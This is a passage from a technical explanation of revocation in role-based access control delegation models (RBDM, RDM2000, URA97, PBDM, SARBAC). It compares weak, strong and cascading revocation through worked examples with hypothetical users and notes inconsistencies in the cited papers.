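| Grant-dependent, 2003 | Cathy |
| Grant-independent, 2001 | Original members of PC1, including Deloris and John |
| Grant-independent, 2003, by delegating role | Original members of PL1, including Deloris and John |
| Grant-independent, 2003, by path | Cathy and John |
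| Grant-independent, 2003, Rule 7 as printed | Any other user with an active role |

The choice matters most when nobody in the path is available. If John and Cathy are both off duty, nobody can remove Mark under the path definition until one of them returns, whereas Deloris could remove him under the definition based on the delegating role. But a definition based only on original members prevents Cathy from revoking the delegation she made. This happens in the 2001 paper's example, where Linda delegated a role but is not listed among the people who may revoke it independently, because she was acting in a role she held by delegation. An organisation that wants both Cathy and Deloris to be able to remove Mark has to enable both relations for PC1.

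### Two delegators, one recipient

Suppose Alice and Dave have each delegated PL1 to Bob. In RBDM0 this does not affect who may revoke the role, because either of them can remove Bob from it altogether. Under a grant-dependent rule, one delegator's decision could undo the other's.

Barka and Sandhu decided that in RBDM1 each delegator can withdraw only his or her own delegation. If Alice revokes, Bob remains in PL1 through Dave, and he leaves the role only when both have revoked. To follow this rule, a system needs a separate record for each delegation:

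- (Alice, Bob, PL1)
- (Dave, Bob, PL1)

Bob is a delegated member of PL1 as long as at least one of these records exists. When Alice revokes her delegation, the system deletes her record and must then check for other records before it deletes (Bob, PL1) from UAD. If it skips the check, Alice will have revoked Dave's delegation too.

An exception applies if Dave received PL1 from Alice. When Alice then revokes Bob's membership, Bob also loses the membership he got from Dave. This conflicts with another part of RBDM1, which allows only original members to delegate. If Dave had PL1 only by delegation from Alice, he could not have delegated it to Bob, so the exception makes sense only for a model with multistep delegation.

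The RBDM1 paper later says that a recipient with several sponsors (its term for delegators) depends on both the sponsoring and the supporting roles, and loses membership if either is revoked. This is also hard to reconcile with the rule. Taken literally, it would remove Bob as soon as Alice lost PL1, even though Dave's delegation was still in force. The two statements agree if each delegation depends on its own delegator and supporting role, and Bob remains a member as long as one complete delegation remains.

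RDM2000 avoids the problem by barring delegation of a role to anyone who already belongs to it. The 2001 paper also justifies this restriction as a way to prevent cycles. Without it, Alice could delegate PL1 to Bob, Bob to Dan, and Dan back to Bob. If Alice then revoked her delegation, Bob would still have one from Dan and Dan would still have one from Bob, so both would stay in the role even though neither delegation could be traced to an original member.

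Under this restriction, there is always exactly one delegator to ask for a revocation, but whoever delegates first controls Bob's membership, and Dave has to wait until Alice's delegation ends. If Dave really needs to delegate the role to Bob, RBDM1's approach serves him better. It serves him less well if Bob turns out to be dishonest, because two people must then revoke their delegations before Bob loses the role.

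### How the rules fail

In their framework paper, Barka and Sandhu weigh slow removal under grant-dependent revocation against friction between members under the grant-independent kind. A simple calculation shows how far apart the rules can be. Suppose that each person with the power to revoke is out of reach on 10 per cent of days, and that in any month each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly revoking Bob's membership. If people act independently of each other, the results are:

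| Who can remove Bob | Chance that removal is impossible on a given day | Chance of wrongful removal in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| One delegator | 10% | 1% |
| Two delegators, who must both act | 19% | 0.01% |
| Any one of five original members | 0.001% | 4.9% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for other values. Adding people who can each revoke alone makes removal easier and mistakes more likely, while requiring two people to agree has the opposite effect. The 0.001 per cent is too optimistic for a team whose members all go home at the same time. Having someone reachable is also not enough, because somebody has to notice the misuse.

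A mistaken revocation is also easier to repair than a late one. If Dave wrongly removes Bob, the loss is an interruption, because Alice can delegate the role again, but nobody can undo the harm if Bob copies confidential files while Alice is on a flight. This favours grant-independent revocation for roles that give access to secrets or money. For the police department's participant officers, who keep a project running day and night, an interruption may be dangerous, which strengthens the case for leaving the decision to the delegator.

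Besides its availability problem, a grant-dependent rule makes an intruder's delegations harder to undo. If an intruder takes over Alice's account and delegates PL1 to an accomplice, no other project lead can remove the accomplice. Under RBDM0's rule, Dave could remove the accomplice, although the intruder could also remove every delegated member of PL1, whoever had delegated the role to them.

These failures leave different traces. The police prototype logs each delegation and revocation with the user's name, date and time, and its management screen keeps authorised, pending and denied requests in separate folders. Zhang and colleagues don't say how to look for a failed revocation, but the records they describe would contain the following:

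| Failure | What the records contain |
|---|---|
| Absent or slow delegator | A delegation still in force, with no revocation; possibly denied requests from other members |
| Compromised delegator | New delegations in the delegator's name, all of them authorised |
| Wrongful revocation | A revocation whose revoking user is not the delegator |
| Conflict between members | Repeated delegations and revocations of one role for one recipient, by different people |

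None of these patterns proves a failure. A grant-independent rule is meant to let someone other than the delegator revoke a role, and the prototype's revocation request has no field for a reason. An auditor who finds that Deloris removed Mark cannot tell from the entry whether she was stopping a leak or acting on a personal quarrel. The compromised account is even harder to spot because its entries look like Alice's ordinary work. The auditor would have to compare them with records outside the log, such as the dates of her leave.

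After each transaction, the prototype notifies only the two users involved, which for a revocation are the user who revokes the role and the user who loses it. If Deloris revokes Mark's role, Cathy gets no message, although she delegated the role to him and may be relying on his work. Under a grant-dependent rule, only the delegator can revoke the role, so she always knows when it is revoked. A system with a grant-independent rule should therefore notify the delegator too.

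Once (Bob, PL1) is gone from UAD, RBDM0's own sets do not show whether Dave revoked the delegation, Alice revoked it, or it expired.

### Delegation through a third party

The discussion so far assumes that delegators carry out the delegation themselves, which Barka and Sandhu call self-acted delegation. Their framework paper also describes agent-acted delegation, in which a member nominates another person, the agent, to do it. This is useful when the member is away or otherwise unable to act. For example, a professor can name another professor to handle delegations on his or her behalf. The agent can usually delegate the role to anyone except himself or herself.

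This makes "only the delegator may revoke" ambiguous. Suppose Alice, before going on leave, asks Dave to delegate PL1 to whoever is free, and Dave chooses Bob. If the system records Dave as the delegator, Alice cannot remove Bob when she returns. If it records Alice, Dave cannot remove Bob while she is away, even though she involved Dave because of her absence. Barka and Sandhu include a diagram of the combinations they consider sensible, which pairs agent-acted delegation with grant-independent revocation and self-acted delegation with grant-dependent revocation. In their text, they are less strict about self-acted delegation and find both kinds of revocation appealing for it.

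Grant-independent revocation resolves the ambiguity over authority, since Alice and Dave are both original members of PL1 and either may remove Bob. The records still need to name both the person who delegated the role and the member he or she acted for. If they named only Dave, an auditor would hold him responsible for a decision that Alice had authorised. If they named only Alice, she would appear to have chosen Bob, whom she may never have met.

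The police prototype involves another kind of third party, a central service outside any user's control. It receives every request to delegate or revoke, checks it against the rules and updates the database, but it doesn't choose recipients or determine who may revoke. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because it keeps the policies and audit records in one place. They recognise that the server may be unavailable in an emergency and suggest that additional servers may be necessary. Without one, an outage would have the same effect as an absent delegator. Even if Cathy were at her desk with full authority to remove Mark, he would keep PC1 until the service came back.

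## Removing a user from a role in a hierarchy

An administrator can delete a user's membership of a role without changing what that user can do. Suppose Bob joined project 1 as an engineer (E1) and later became a production engineer (PE1), and nobody deleted the earlier entry. UA then contains both (Bob, E1) and (Bob, PE1). If an administrator deletes (Bob, E1), Bob is still an implicit member of E1, because PE1 is senior to it. He can activate the same roles and use the same permissions as before.

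Researchers disagree about whether UA should contain such overlapping pairs. Sandhu's lecture slides, *Administrative RBAC ARBAC97* (2001), describe them as allowed and useful. They might serve as a fallback, since Bob would still be an engineer if he lost PE1. Crampton and Loizou, in *Administrative Scope* (2003), consider them redundant, because the system can work out Bob's membership of E1 from PE1 and the hierarchy. A system that accepts such pairs needs revocation rules that handle them.

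### The range of revocation

Formally, URA97's can_revoke relation is a subset of AR × 2^R, where AR is the set of administrative roles and 2^R is the set of all subsets of the ordinary roles R. The second part of each entry is its range of revocation. A range is written with its two end points, and a square bracket includes the end point while a round one leaves it out:

- [x, y] = {r : x ≤ r ≤ y}
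- [x, y) = {r : x ≤ r < y}
- (x, y] = {r : x < r ≤ y}
- (x, y) = {r : x < r < y}

Sandhu and colleagues print these inequalities the other way round when they first define ranges, which would leave no roles in [E1, PL1). The order given here fits their examples.

The engineering department has four administrative roles. Each project has a project security officer role (PSO1 and PSO2), the DSO role is senior to both, and the senior security officer role (SSO) is senior to all three. Their sample ranges are:

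| Administrative role | Range | Roles in the range |
|---|---|---|
| PSO1 | [E1, PL1) | E1, PE1, QE1 |
| PSO2 | [E2, PL2) | E2, PE2, QE2 |
| DSO | (ED, DIR) | All eight project roles |
| SSO | [ED, DIR] | ED, DIR and all eight project roles |

Ranges save work when the hierarchy grows. If the department adds a third project between ED and DIR, the DSO's range covers its roles without a new entry. The company-wide role E is in none of the four ranges, so these officers cannot remove anyone from it. In URA97, creating and deleting users is a central task outside the model.

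### Weak revocation

When officer u weakly revokes user v from role x, the system takes three steps:

1. It looks for (v, x) in UA. If the pair is missing, v is not an explicit member of x and nothing changes.
2. It looks for an entry (b, Y) in can_revoke such that Y contains x and u has b, or an administrative role senior to b, active in the session.
3. If it finds one, it deletes (v, x) from UA. Otherwise nothing changes.

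Sandhu and Bhamidipati (1999), in *Role-based administration of user-role assignment*, apply this procedure to four people on project 1. In their example, Alice is a project security officer with only PSO1 active, not the project lead of the earlier sections, and Cathy is an engineer. Alice weakly revokes each person from E1:

| User | Explicit member of | Change to UA | Still has E1's permissions? |
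|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | E1 | Loses E1 | No |
| Cathy | PE1, QE1 | None | Yes, through PE1 and QE1 |
| Dave | E1, PE1, QE1, PL1 | Loses E1 | Yes, through the other three roles |
| Eve | PL1, DIR | None | Yes, through PL1 and DIR |

Alice has the authority to make all four requests, but only Bob loses any access.

An officer can leave access in place deliberately. Suppose Bob is moving to another department, and the senior security officer weakly revokes him from ED while he is still a production engineer. He remains an implicit member of ED through PE1, so he can finish his project work before a project security officer removes him from PE1. Sandhu and colleagues see this as a graceful way for him to leave the department.

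Bob's assignment to PE1 required membership of ED, but URA97 checks prerequisites only at assignment, so losing his explicit ED membership doesn't undo it. He also still meets the ED condition through PE1, so officers can assign him to further engineering roles unless the organisation freezes new assignments.

### Strong revocation

Strong revocation is meant for cases in which the user must lose the role's permissions altogether. When u strongly revokes v from x, the system does the following:

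1. It finds every role y, equal or senior to x, of which v is an explicit member.
2. For each y, it checks whether u could weakly revoke v from y in the current session.
3. If every check succeeds, it deletes all these pairs from UA. If any check fails, it deletes none of them.

In Sandhu and colleagues' main example, Alice again has only PSO1 active, with the range [E1, PL1), and strongly revokes four users from E1. Bob, Cathy and Eve start with different memberships this time:

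| User | Explicit member of | Roles outside Alice's range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | E1, PE1 | None | Loses E1 and PE1 |
| Cathy | E1, PE1, QE1 | None | Loses all three |
| Dave | E1, PE1, QE1, PL1 | PL1 | No change |
| Eve | E1, PE1, QE1, PL1, DIR | PL1, DIR | No change |

Alice's range goes up to PL1 but excludes it, so she cannot remove Dave, though a department security officer (DSO) could. Eve is also the director, and DIR is outside the DSO's range too, so only a senior security officer can strongly revoke her from E1.

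Bob loses the production engineer role, PE1, although the request was to remove him only from E1. URA97 cannot take E1's permissions from him and leave him in PE1, because PE1 inherits them.

Crampton and Loizou argue that weak and strong revocation differ only if a user is explicitly assigned to both a senior role and one of its juniors. This is true when the user is an explicit member of the role named in the request, but not for Cathy in the weak-revocation example. She explicitly holds only PE1 and QE1, which are incomparable. Weakly revoking her from E1 does nothing, but strongly revoking her removes her from both PE1 and QE1.

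Sandhu and Bhamidipati also give a second version of the strong algorithm, which contains a slip. It collects the officer's ranges that contain x, merges them, and checks that all the user's roles senior to x lie in the merged set. They say that replacing PSO1's range [E1, PL1) with three one-role ranges, [E1, E1], [PE1, PE1] and [QE1, QE1], would give the same results. But given a request to remove Bob from E1, the algorithm as printed would collect only [E1, E1], find PE1 outside the merged set, and refuse. The three-step version above checks each role separately and gives the intended result.

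### Revoking only what the officer can reach

ARBAC97 permits an alternative in which the system carries out the weak revocations that succeed and ignores the rest. Sandhu's slides call it "revoke within range". For Bob and Cathy it makes no difference, since all their revocations succeed. Dave's case changes:

| | Dave is an explicit member of | Dave is an implicit member of |
|---|---|---|
| Before | E1, PE1, QE1, PL1 | E1, PE1, QE1, ED, E |
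| After | PL1 | E1, PE1, QE1, ED, E |

The system deletes three of Dave's four pairs, but he loses no permissions. PL1 inherits all of E1's permissions, so he can still do an engineer's work on the project. The same happens with Eve, who keeps PL1 and DIR.

The deletions matter only if a department security officer later weakly revokes Dave from PL1. Under the partial option, he then loses all membership in project 1, because he has no explicit membership left below PL1. If the system had rejected Alice's whole request, he would go back to being an engineer. The partial option is therefore useful when a second officer will complete the removal, but dangerous when the system reports success and Alice concludes that Dave has been removed.

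Sandhu and Bhamidipati preferred all-or-nothing revocation because its meaning is clearer. It is also the safer default, because an officer whose request is rejected knows that somebody else has to act.

### Memberships that end automatically

Strong revocation works up the hierarchy, but every revocation also automatically affects junior roles. Sandhu and colleagues state in Property 1 of URA97 that a user who loses explicit membership in role b also loses implicit membership in a junior role a, unless the user is also an explicit member of another role c senior to a.

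For example, Cathy is an explicit member of PE1 and QE1, and an implicit member of E1 through both. If an officer removes her from PE1, she still belongs to E1 through QE1. If the officer then removes her from QE1 as well, her membership of E1 ends without a separate request. Had she also been an explicit member of E1, she would have remained one after both removals.

The property also explains which roles Bob keeps after Alice strongly revokes him from E1. He had to belong to ED before he could join the project, and strong revocation from E1 does not affect roles below E1. If UA still contains (Bob, ED), he remains in the department and eligible for other project roles. Removing him from engineering requires a strong revocation from ED, and only the senior security officer's range includes ED.

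### Taking a permission away from a role

An administrator can also change a role's permissions without changing its members. In PRA97, the can_revokep relation has the same form as can_revoke but authorises the deletion of pairs from PA.

A permission is explicitly assigned to role x if PA contains the pair (permission, x). It is implicitly assigned to x if PA assigns it to a role junior to x, because senior roles inherit from junior ones. The direction of strong revocation is therefore reversed:

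| | Removing a user from x | Removing a permission from x |
|---|---|---|
| Weak revocation deletes | (user, x) | (permission, x) |
| Access survives through | An explicit membership in a senior role | An explicit assignment to a junior role |
| Strong revocation also covers | Roles senior to x | Roles junior to x |

Suppose PA assigns the permission to approve designs to both PL1 and PE1. If an administrator weakly revokes it from PL1, project leads still have it, because PL1 inherits it from PE1. A strong revocation from PL1 deletes both assignments, so production engineers lose the permission too, even if the administrator was concerned only about project leads.

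The all-or-nothing rule applies here too. In the sample entries, a project security officer for project 1 may take permissions away only from PE1 and QE1, so if a permission is also explicitly assigned to E1, the officer's strong revocation of it from PE1 fails.

Removing a permission from a role affects every member, so it is a poor response to misconduct by one person. It works better when the role allows too much.

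### Taking back part of a delegated role

PBDM's temporary roles let a delegator reduce one recipient's permissions without changing the original role. In an example from Zhang, Oh and Sandhu, John leads a software project and wants Jenny, an ordinary project member, to be able to change the schedule and do the work of a programming engineer (PE). He creates the temporary role D1, adds the permission change_schedule and the role PE to it, and makes Jenny a member.

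John can later take this back in three ways:

- He can remove Jenny from D1, and she loses both parts.
- He can take change_schedule out of D1, and she keeps PE.
- He can delete D1, and everyone in it loses both parts.

If John had also put Scott in D1, removing change_schedule from D1 would affect both recipients. To treat them differently, he would have to create a temporary role for each.

Regular roles cannot inherit from a temporary role. If the quality engineer role were senior to D1, all quality engineers and everyone senior to them would get change_schedule without an administrator's approval. The restriction also simplifies revocation, because nobody can be an implicit member of D1 through a regular role.

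Jenny belongs to D1, which is senior to PE, so she inherits implicit membership in PE. To end that membership, John has to change D1 or remove her from it.

PBDM2 is the version in which administrators delegate to a role rather than a person, so it cannot single out a recipient. For example, when an administrator assigns a temporary role to a special layer of the quality engineer role, all quality engineers receive its permissions. The layer has no hierarchy, so project leads do not inherit them. Zhang, Oh and Sandhu list three ways to revoke: take permissions out of the temporary role, revoke that role, or make a permission non-delegatable. None of these removes the delegated permissions from one quality engineer without removing them from the others.

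### Deactivating a role

Sometimes an administrator needs to stop everybody from using a role. Deleting the role may not be possible, because ARBAC97 prohibits deleting an end point of a range in can_assign, can_revoke or can_modify, the relation that governs changes to the hierarchy. The range would be meaningless without its end point. E1 and PL1 are both end points, so neither can be deleted.

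The administrator can instead deactivate such a role, so that its members can no longer activate it in a session. The role keeps its users, its permissions and its place in the hierarchy, and administrators can still remove users and permissions from it.

Deactivating a role only partly blocks the use of its permissions, because senior roles still inherit them. Suppose an officer deactivates E1 because engineers are misusing one of its permissions. Dan, who belongs to the project only through E1, can no longer use that permission. But Bob can still use it by opening a session with PE1 active, and so can every project lead and the director.

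To close the gap by deactivation alone, the officer would also have to deactivate PE1, QE1, PL1 and DIR. This would stop all work on project 1 and leave project 2 without a usable director role. If the problem is a single permission, revoking that permission through PRA97 is better. The gap is smaller near the top of the hierarchy. For example, if PL1 is inactive, only the director can still use its permissions.

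Deleting a role that is not an end point doesn't necessarily end its members' access either. ARBAC97 allows two policies. Under the first, an administrator may delete only an empty role. Under the second, the system moves the deleted role's users to the roles immediately below it and its permissions to the roles immediately above. If an administrator deletes PE1 under the second policy, Bob becomes an explicit member of E1, and PL1 receives PE1's permissions. Bob loses only the permissions that PE1 had added to those of E1.

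### Different meanings of "strong"

The delegation models also have a strong revocation, but it does not always remove the same memberships as URA97's.

Strong revocation in RDM2000 also applies to senior roles, but it removes only delegated memberships. Zhang and colleagues define it as weak revocation from the named role and from every senior role that the user holds by delegation. In their police example, the director John strongly revokes Cathy from PL1, and she also loses a delegated membership in DIR. If an administrator had assigned her to DIR, she would keep that membership and, through it, PL1's permissions. This is reasonable, since a delegator should not be able to undo an administrator's assignment.

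The additional removals are grant-independent even when the original request is grant-dependent, so nobody has the authority to make them in an organisation that uses only the default, grant-dependent setting. Zhang and colleagues warn that a strong revocation may have no effect if one of these removals fails.

Their Rule 9, which authorises the additional removals, also seems to check the wrong role. As printed, it tests whether the revoking user may remove the recipient from the junior role named in the request, but it should test whether they may remove the recipient from the senior role that the recipient is about to lose. Otherwise, someone with authority over only PL1 could remove a delegated director.

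According to Barka and Sandhu, a user strongly revoked from a role in RBDM1 is also weakly revoked from all roles junior to it. In URA97, even a weak revocation removes the user's implicit memberships in junior roles, by Property 1. If RBDM1's rule also covers explicit memberships, it removes too much. When Alice, the project lead, ended her delegation of PL1 to Bob, he would also lose PE1, the role he held before she delegated anything to him. Barka and Sandhu probably meant only memberships that came from the delegation, since they explain that the delegator's revocation removes every related delegation.

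Suppose Bob is assigned to PE1, Alice has delegated PL1 to him, and Frank has delegated DIR to him. The same request, to revoke Bob strongly from PL1, then has these results if the revoking user has the necessary authority:

| Definition | Explicit memberships Bob loses | What Bob can still do |
|---|---|---|
| URA97 | PL1, DIR | Work as a production engineer |
| RDM2000 | PL1, DIR | Work as a production engineer |
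| RBDM1, read literally | PL1, PE1 | Everything a director can do |
| RBDM1, delegated memberships only | PL1 | Everything a director can do |

An administrator used to URA97 who relied on strong revocation in an RBDM1 system would expect Bob to be left with a production engineer's permissions, but he would still have all of a director's. Conversely, an administrator who expects strong revocation to run downwards could remove a user from the director role while trying to remove them from junior roles.

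The example also contradicts Barka and Sandhu's statement that weak revocation does not apply in RBDM1. They describe weak revocation as leaving a user with implicit membership in the role just revoked, as happens here to Bob, who is still an implicit member of PL1 through DIR.

"Strong revocation" has yet another meaning in ownership-based systems, where it also overrides other people's grants of the same permission. A revocation screen should therefore list the memberships it will delete and those through which the user would keep access, without relying on the word "strong".

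### Administrative scope in place of ranges

Crampton and Loizou object that ARBAC97's ranges are too rigid. An administrator has to define them in advance, and the model has no rules for updating them when the hierarchy changes. Most of their criticism concerns editing the hierarchy, but their alternative model, SARBAC, also changes who can remove a user from a role.

SARBAC derives an officer's authority from the hierarchy itself. The administrative scope of a role r contains r and every role below it from which all upward paths lead through r:

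S(r) = {s : s ≤ r and ↑s \ ↑r ⊆ ↓r}

Here ↑s is the set of roles equal or senior to s, ↓r is the set of roles equal or junior to r, and the backslash means "without". The scope of PL1 is {PL1, PE1, QE1, E1}. It excludes ED because another path leads up from ED through the second project.

An administrative role's scope comes from the ordinary roles it controls. If PSO1 controls PL1, PSO1's scope includes the same four roles. A project security officer can then revoke a user from any of them, and the model needs no can_revoke relation.

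Crampton and Loizou's comparison of URA97 and SARBAC includes one user revocation, in which the project security officer removes Anne from QE1. Both models allow it. They differ on removing Dave from his roles, because PL1 is outside URA97's range [E1, PL1) but inside SARBAC's scope. The officer can remove him from all four of his roles only under SARBAC.

The scope also changes with the hierarchy. Suppose the department security officer adds a role X that is senior to QE1 and junior to DIR but unrelated to PL1. Paths now lead up from QE1 and E1 through X, bypassing PL1, so both roles drop out of PSO1's scope, leaving {PL1, PE1}. The project security officer can no longer remove even Dan, who holds only E1, so a more senior officer has to do it.

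With a fixed range, the project security officer could still have removed Dan. Strong revocation would fail only for a user who also belonged to X, because X would lie outside the range. SARBAC's rule is therefore stricter here than revocation alone requires. ARBAC97 avoids the situation by forbidding the department security officer to add X.

SARBAC also reduces the need for deactivation. In Crampton and Loizou's example, the project security officer can delete E1 or PL1, and the model updates the relations that mention the deleted role.

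### URA97 in Oracle

Sandhu and Bhamidipati implemented URA97 on the Oracle database system, which already had hierarchical roles. Oracle's revoke command resembles weak revocation and never removes a user from senior roles, so they had to build strong revocation.

The Oracle implementation has three stored procedures, ASSIGN, WEAK_REVOKE and STRONG_REVOKE. An officer calls one with the user's name, the role and the administrative role the officer is acting under. Oracle runs a stored procedure with the privileges of its owner, here the database administrator, so officers can change role memberships within their ranges without having Oracle's general privileges to grant and revoke roles. The procedures log every attempt and its outcome, including failed strong revocations.

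Storing can_revoke took a single table, but working out who belonged to a role was harder. Oracle kept explicit memberships in its system tables but had no convenient test for implicit membership and no direct way to list the roles in a range. Its queries could follow the hierarchy up or down from a given role but couldn't stop at a chosen end point, so Sandhu and Bhamidipati ran several queries and took the roles that appeared in all the results.

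URA97 considers all the administrative roles active in an officer's session, but each procedure in the implementation accepts only one. If a user's senior roles are split between the ranges of two administrative roles, an officer with both active should be able to revoke the user strongly. The procedure would reject the request unless the officer could name a third administrative role senior to both. Sandhu and Bhamidipati planned to let officers specify several roles at once.

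## Deciding what happens to roles that were passed on

When a user loses a delegated role, the people they passed it to may still hold it. Suppose Alice, a project lead, has delegated PL1 to Bob, a production engineer, and Bob has delegated it to Charlie, a quality engineer. Under Barka and Sandhu's approach, Charlie loses PL1 when Bob does. In URA97, a user never loses a role because another user has lost one. In RDM2000, the person revoking Bob's role chooses whether Charlie keeps it.

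### Three events that start a cascade

In their framework paper, Barka and Sandhu make Bob's membership of PL1 depend on two others. One is Alice's membership of PL1, which they call the sponsoring role because the delegation came from it. The other is Bob's membership of PE1, his supporting role. Three events can therefore start a cascade:

| Event | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice revokes PL1 from Bob | Keeps PL1 | Loses PL1, keeps PE1 | Loses PL1 |
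| Alice loses PL1 | Loses PL1 | Loses PL1, keeps PE1 | Loses PL1 |
| Bob loses PE1 | Keeps PL1 | Loses PL1 and PE1 | Loses PL1 |

A cascade runs only from delegator to recipient. If Charlie lost QE1, his own supporting role, he would also lose PL1, but Bob and Alice would keep it.

RBDM0 and RBDM1 have only single-step delegation, so Charlie could not receive PL1 in either. Under RBDM1, Bob still loses PL1 and the roles he held through it if a security officer removes Alice from PL1 or if he loses PE1.

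The third event is hard to define. Suppose the organisation's rule allows Alice to delegate PL1 to any member of E1, and Bob qualifies through PE1. An officer moves him from production to quality engineering by replacing (Bob, PE1) with (Bob, QE1). He still belongs to E1, so Alice could immediately delegate PL1 to him again. But Barka and Sandhu define the supporting role as the one the recipient belonged to before the delegation. This suggests PE1, and on that reading Bob loses PL1. Checking whether he still meets the rule's condition would avoid this pointless removal. Even then, the officer should add QE1 before deleting PE1. Otherwise Bob briefly belongs to neither, and a system that reacts at once would remove PL1 from him and everyone below him in the delegation chain.

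Promotion raises the same problem for the second event. If Alice becomes director, an officer may replace (Alice, PL1) with (Alice, DIR). She is then an implicit member of PL1 and can still delegate it under RBDM1. Ending Bob's delegation would make little sense while Alice still has the authority to grant it, so this event should trigger revocation only when she has lost all membership of PL1, explicit and implicit.

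### Why URA97 does not cascade

URA97 has neither kind of dependence. An administrator's grants remain in force after the administrator loses their own role, because the grants serve the organisation. Sandhu and colleagues apply this to revocations too, so the users Dorothy removed stay removed after she leaves the DSO role. URA97 could not cascade revocations from Dorothy in any case, because UA does not record who made an assignment.

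Second, a prerequisite condition has to hold only at the moment of assignment. Sandhu and colleagues call such conditions enabling, unlike invariants, which must always hold. In one of their examples, a project security officer may assign an engineer to PE1 only if the engineer is not in QE1, and vice versa, but a department security officer may assign an engineer to both roles. If a project security officer assigns Bob to PE1 and a department security officer later adds him to QE1, Bob remains in PE1 even though the condition for the first assignment no longer holds.

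Sandhu and colleagues consider this the right result, and another of their sample entries supports this view. It lets the project security officer promote someone to PL1 only if they belong to both PE1 and QE1. If the system enforced the first condition continuously, adding Bob to QE1 would remove him from PE1, and he would no longer qualify for promotion. The promotion itself would also break the condition, because every member of PL1 is an implicit member of QE1.

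The drawback is that a user can keep a role after becoming ineligible for it. Sandhu and colleagues suggest limiting this with an extra role called EF, for "engineering frozen". The organisation changes every can_assign entry for engineering roles to require that the user not belong to EF. If Bob is leaving engineering gradually, an officer puts him in EF, and he keeps his current roles but cannot receive new engineering roles.

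### A change of job and a discovered abuse

URA97's approach suits assignments made for the organisation, and a cascade suits delegations made on the delegator's own authority. Neither approach takes into account the reason for the removal, which also matters.

Suppose the organisation discovers that a security officer sold role memberships. URA97 leaves all of them in place, even though the usual argument for keeping them, that each one met an organisational need, no longer applies. Somebody has to find the officer's assignments in a log, if there is one, and review each one. Cascading revocation would be faster but would also remove everyone the officer had assigned properly.

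With delegation, the difficult case is a delegator who loses the role for an innocent reason. If Alice changes jobs while Bob is standing in for her, the second trigger removes Bob on the day Alice leaves, when the project most needs a lead. An officer can prevent this by assigning PL1 to Bob directly. Because RBDM0 and RBDM1 keep original and delegated members separate, the officer has to replace the delegation with the assignment in one step.

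If an intruder has taken over Alice's account, by contrast, the organisation wants a cascade, since Bob may be an accomplice and may have passed the role on. The cascade still removes too much if Alice made some delegations herself before the intrusion, because none of the three triggers distinguishes delegations by date.

### The eight schemes in RDM2000

In RDM2000, a revocation involves three choices. It can be grant-dependent or grant-independent, weak or strong, and cascading or non-cascading. Since each choice has two options, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 schemes, which Zhang and colleagues identify by four-letter codes:

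| | Grant-dependent | Grant-independent |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, non-cascading | WNDR | WNIR |
| Weak, cascading | WCDR | WCIR |
| Strong, non-cascading | SNDR | SNIR |
| Strong, cascading | SCDR | SCIR |

Their paper spells out some of the codes wrongly, describing SCDR as a weak revocation, for instance, but the letters themselves are consistent.

Weak non-cascading revocation is the basic operation, and the other schemes combine several of these:

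- A strong non-cascading revocation removes the user from the named role and from every senior role that he or she holds by delegation.
- A weak cascading revocation removes the user from the named role and removes everyone whose membership derives from that assignment.
- A strong cascading revocation does both.

The last definition can leave some delegations in place. Suppose Cathy holds both PL1 and DIR by delegation and has used DIR to delegate PC2 to another officer. John then orders a strong cascading revocation of PL1. This also removes Cathy from DIR, but it cascades only to delegations she made through PL1. The other officer therefore keeps PC2, even though John chose the most thorough of the eight schemes. To prevent this, the system would have to cascade from every assignment it removes.

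In the police tree, Mark and Lewis hold PC1 through Cathy. If John weakly revokes PL1 from her, the results are:

| Membership | Non-cascading | Cascading |
|---|---|---|
| Cathy in PL1 | Ends | Ends |
| Cathy in roles assigned by an administrator | Continues | Continues |
| Mark in PC1 | Continues | Ends |
| Lewis in PC1 | Continues | Ends |
| David in PC2 | Continues | Continues |

David keeps his role in both cases because John delegated it to him directly. A strong revocation would give the same results here, since Cathy has no delegated role senior to PL1.

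Zhang and colleagues treat the removals of Mark and Lewis as grant-independent, even when John's request is grant-dependent. A cascade can therefore remove people whom John could not remove individually.

The difference between cascading and non-cascading revocation grows quickly with the size of the delegation tree. If each person delegates to ten others down to depth 3, revoking one person at depth 1 ends 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 memberships with cascading and only one without it. Users choose the scheme themselves, and Zhang and colleagues stress that users need to understand what it does.

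### Repairing the tree

After a non-cascading revocation, Mark and Lewis hold a role that they received from someone who is no longer in the tree. Zhang and colleagues call this a hole. Records D2 and D3 still list (Cathy, PL1) as the source, but DLGT may link only current user assignments, so neither record can stay as it is. Under the grant-dependent rule, nobody could revoke Mark's role either, because only Cathy delegated it to him and she can no longer activate PL1.

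Under the repair that Zhang and colleagues suggest, John takes over Cathy's delegations and replaces her in both records:

- D2 becomes ((John, DIR), (Mark, PC1)).
- D3 becomes ((John, DIR), (Lewis, PC1)).

The tree then has only two levels:

```
(John, DIR)               depth 0
├── (Mark, PC1)           depth 1   by the new D2
├── (Lewis, PC1)          depth 1   by the new D3
└── (David, PC2)          depth 1   by D4
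```

John can now revoke any of the three directly. The repair gives him only delegations he could have made himself, because as director he is senior to PL1 and can use the same can_delegate entry that Cathy used.

However, it loosens the depth limit. Mark was at depth 2, where a limit of n = 2 stopped him from delegating. At depth 1 he passes the test and can delegate PC1 if an entry covers his request and his own delegation allows it. If he delegates it and John later removes him without cascading, his recipient moves up and can delegate too. The tree never exceeds depth 2, but the role can pass through any number of people. An organisation that uses the limit to keep roles close to their original members would have to store each recipient's depth at the time of delegation and not change it during repairs.

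Under a grant-independent rule, the person who revokes may not be on Mark's path. If another director removed Cathy and took over her delegations, Mark would move to that director's tree. A later cascade from John would not revoke Mark's membership, even though it began with John's delegation.

### When the original assignment goes

Zhang and colleagues do not say what happens when a security officer removes John from DIR. Their eight schemes revoke delegated memberships, but John's membership is an original assignment at the root of the delegation tree. The repair cannot be applied here because John has no delegator above him, and the security officer holds an administrative role, which the model excludes from delegation. The tree must still change, since every delegation path has to start from an original assignment.

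Barka and Sandhu's second trigger would remove Cathy, Mark, Lewis and David. If John retired as director, this would disrupt two police projects for no security reason. It might be better to let his successor take over D1 and D4, which would preserve the tree and give someone the authority to end each delegation. URA97 similarly lets a new administrator revoke a predecessor's assignments. If John left because he had misused the role, removing all four would be safer, and his successor could delegate again to those who still need access.

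### Two delegators with a common source

A cascade becomes harder to follow when the same person receives a role twice. In a case from RBDM1, Alice and Dave have both delegated PL1 to Bob, and Dave himself received PL1 from Alice:

```
Alice ──────────► Bob
  └───► Dave ───► Bob
```

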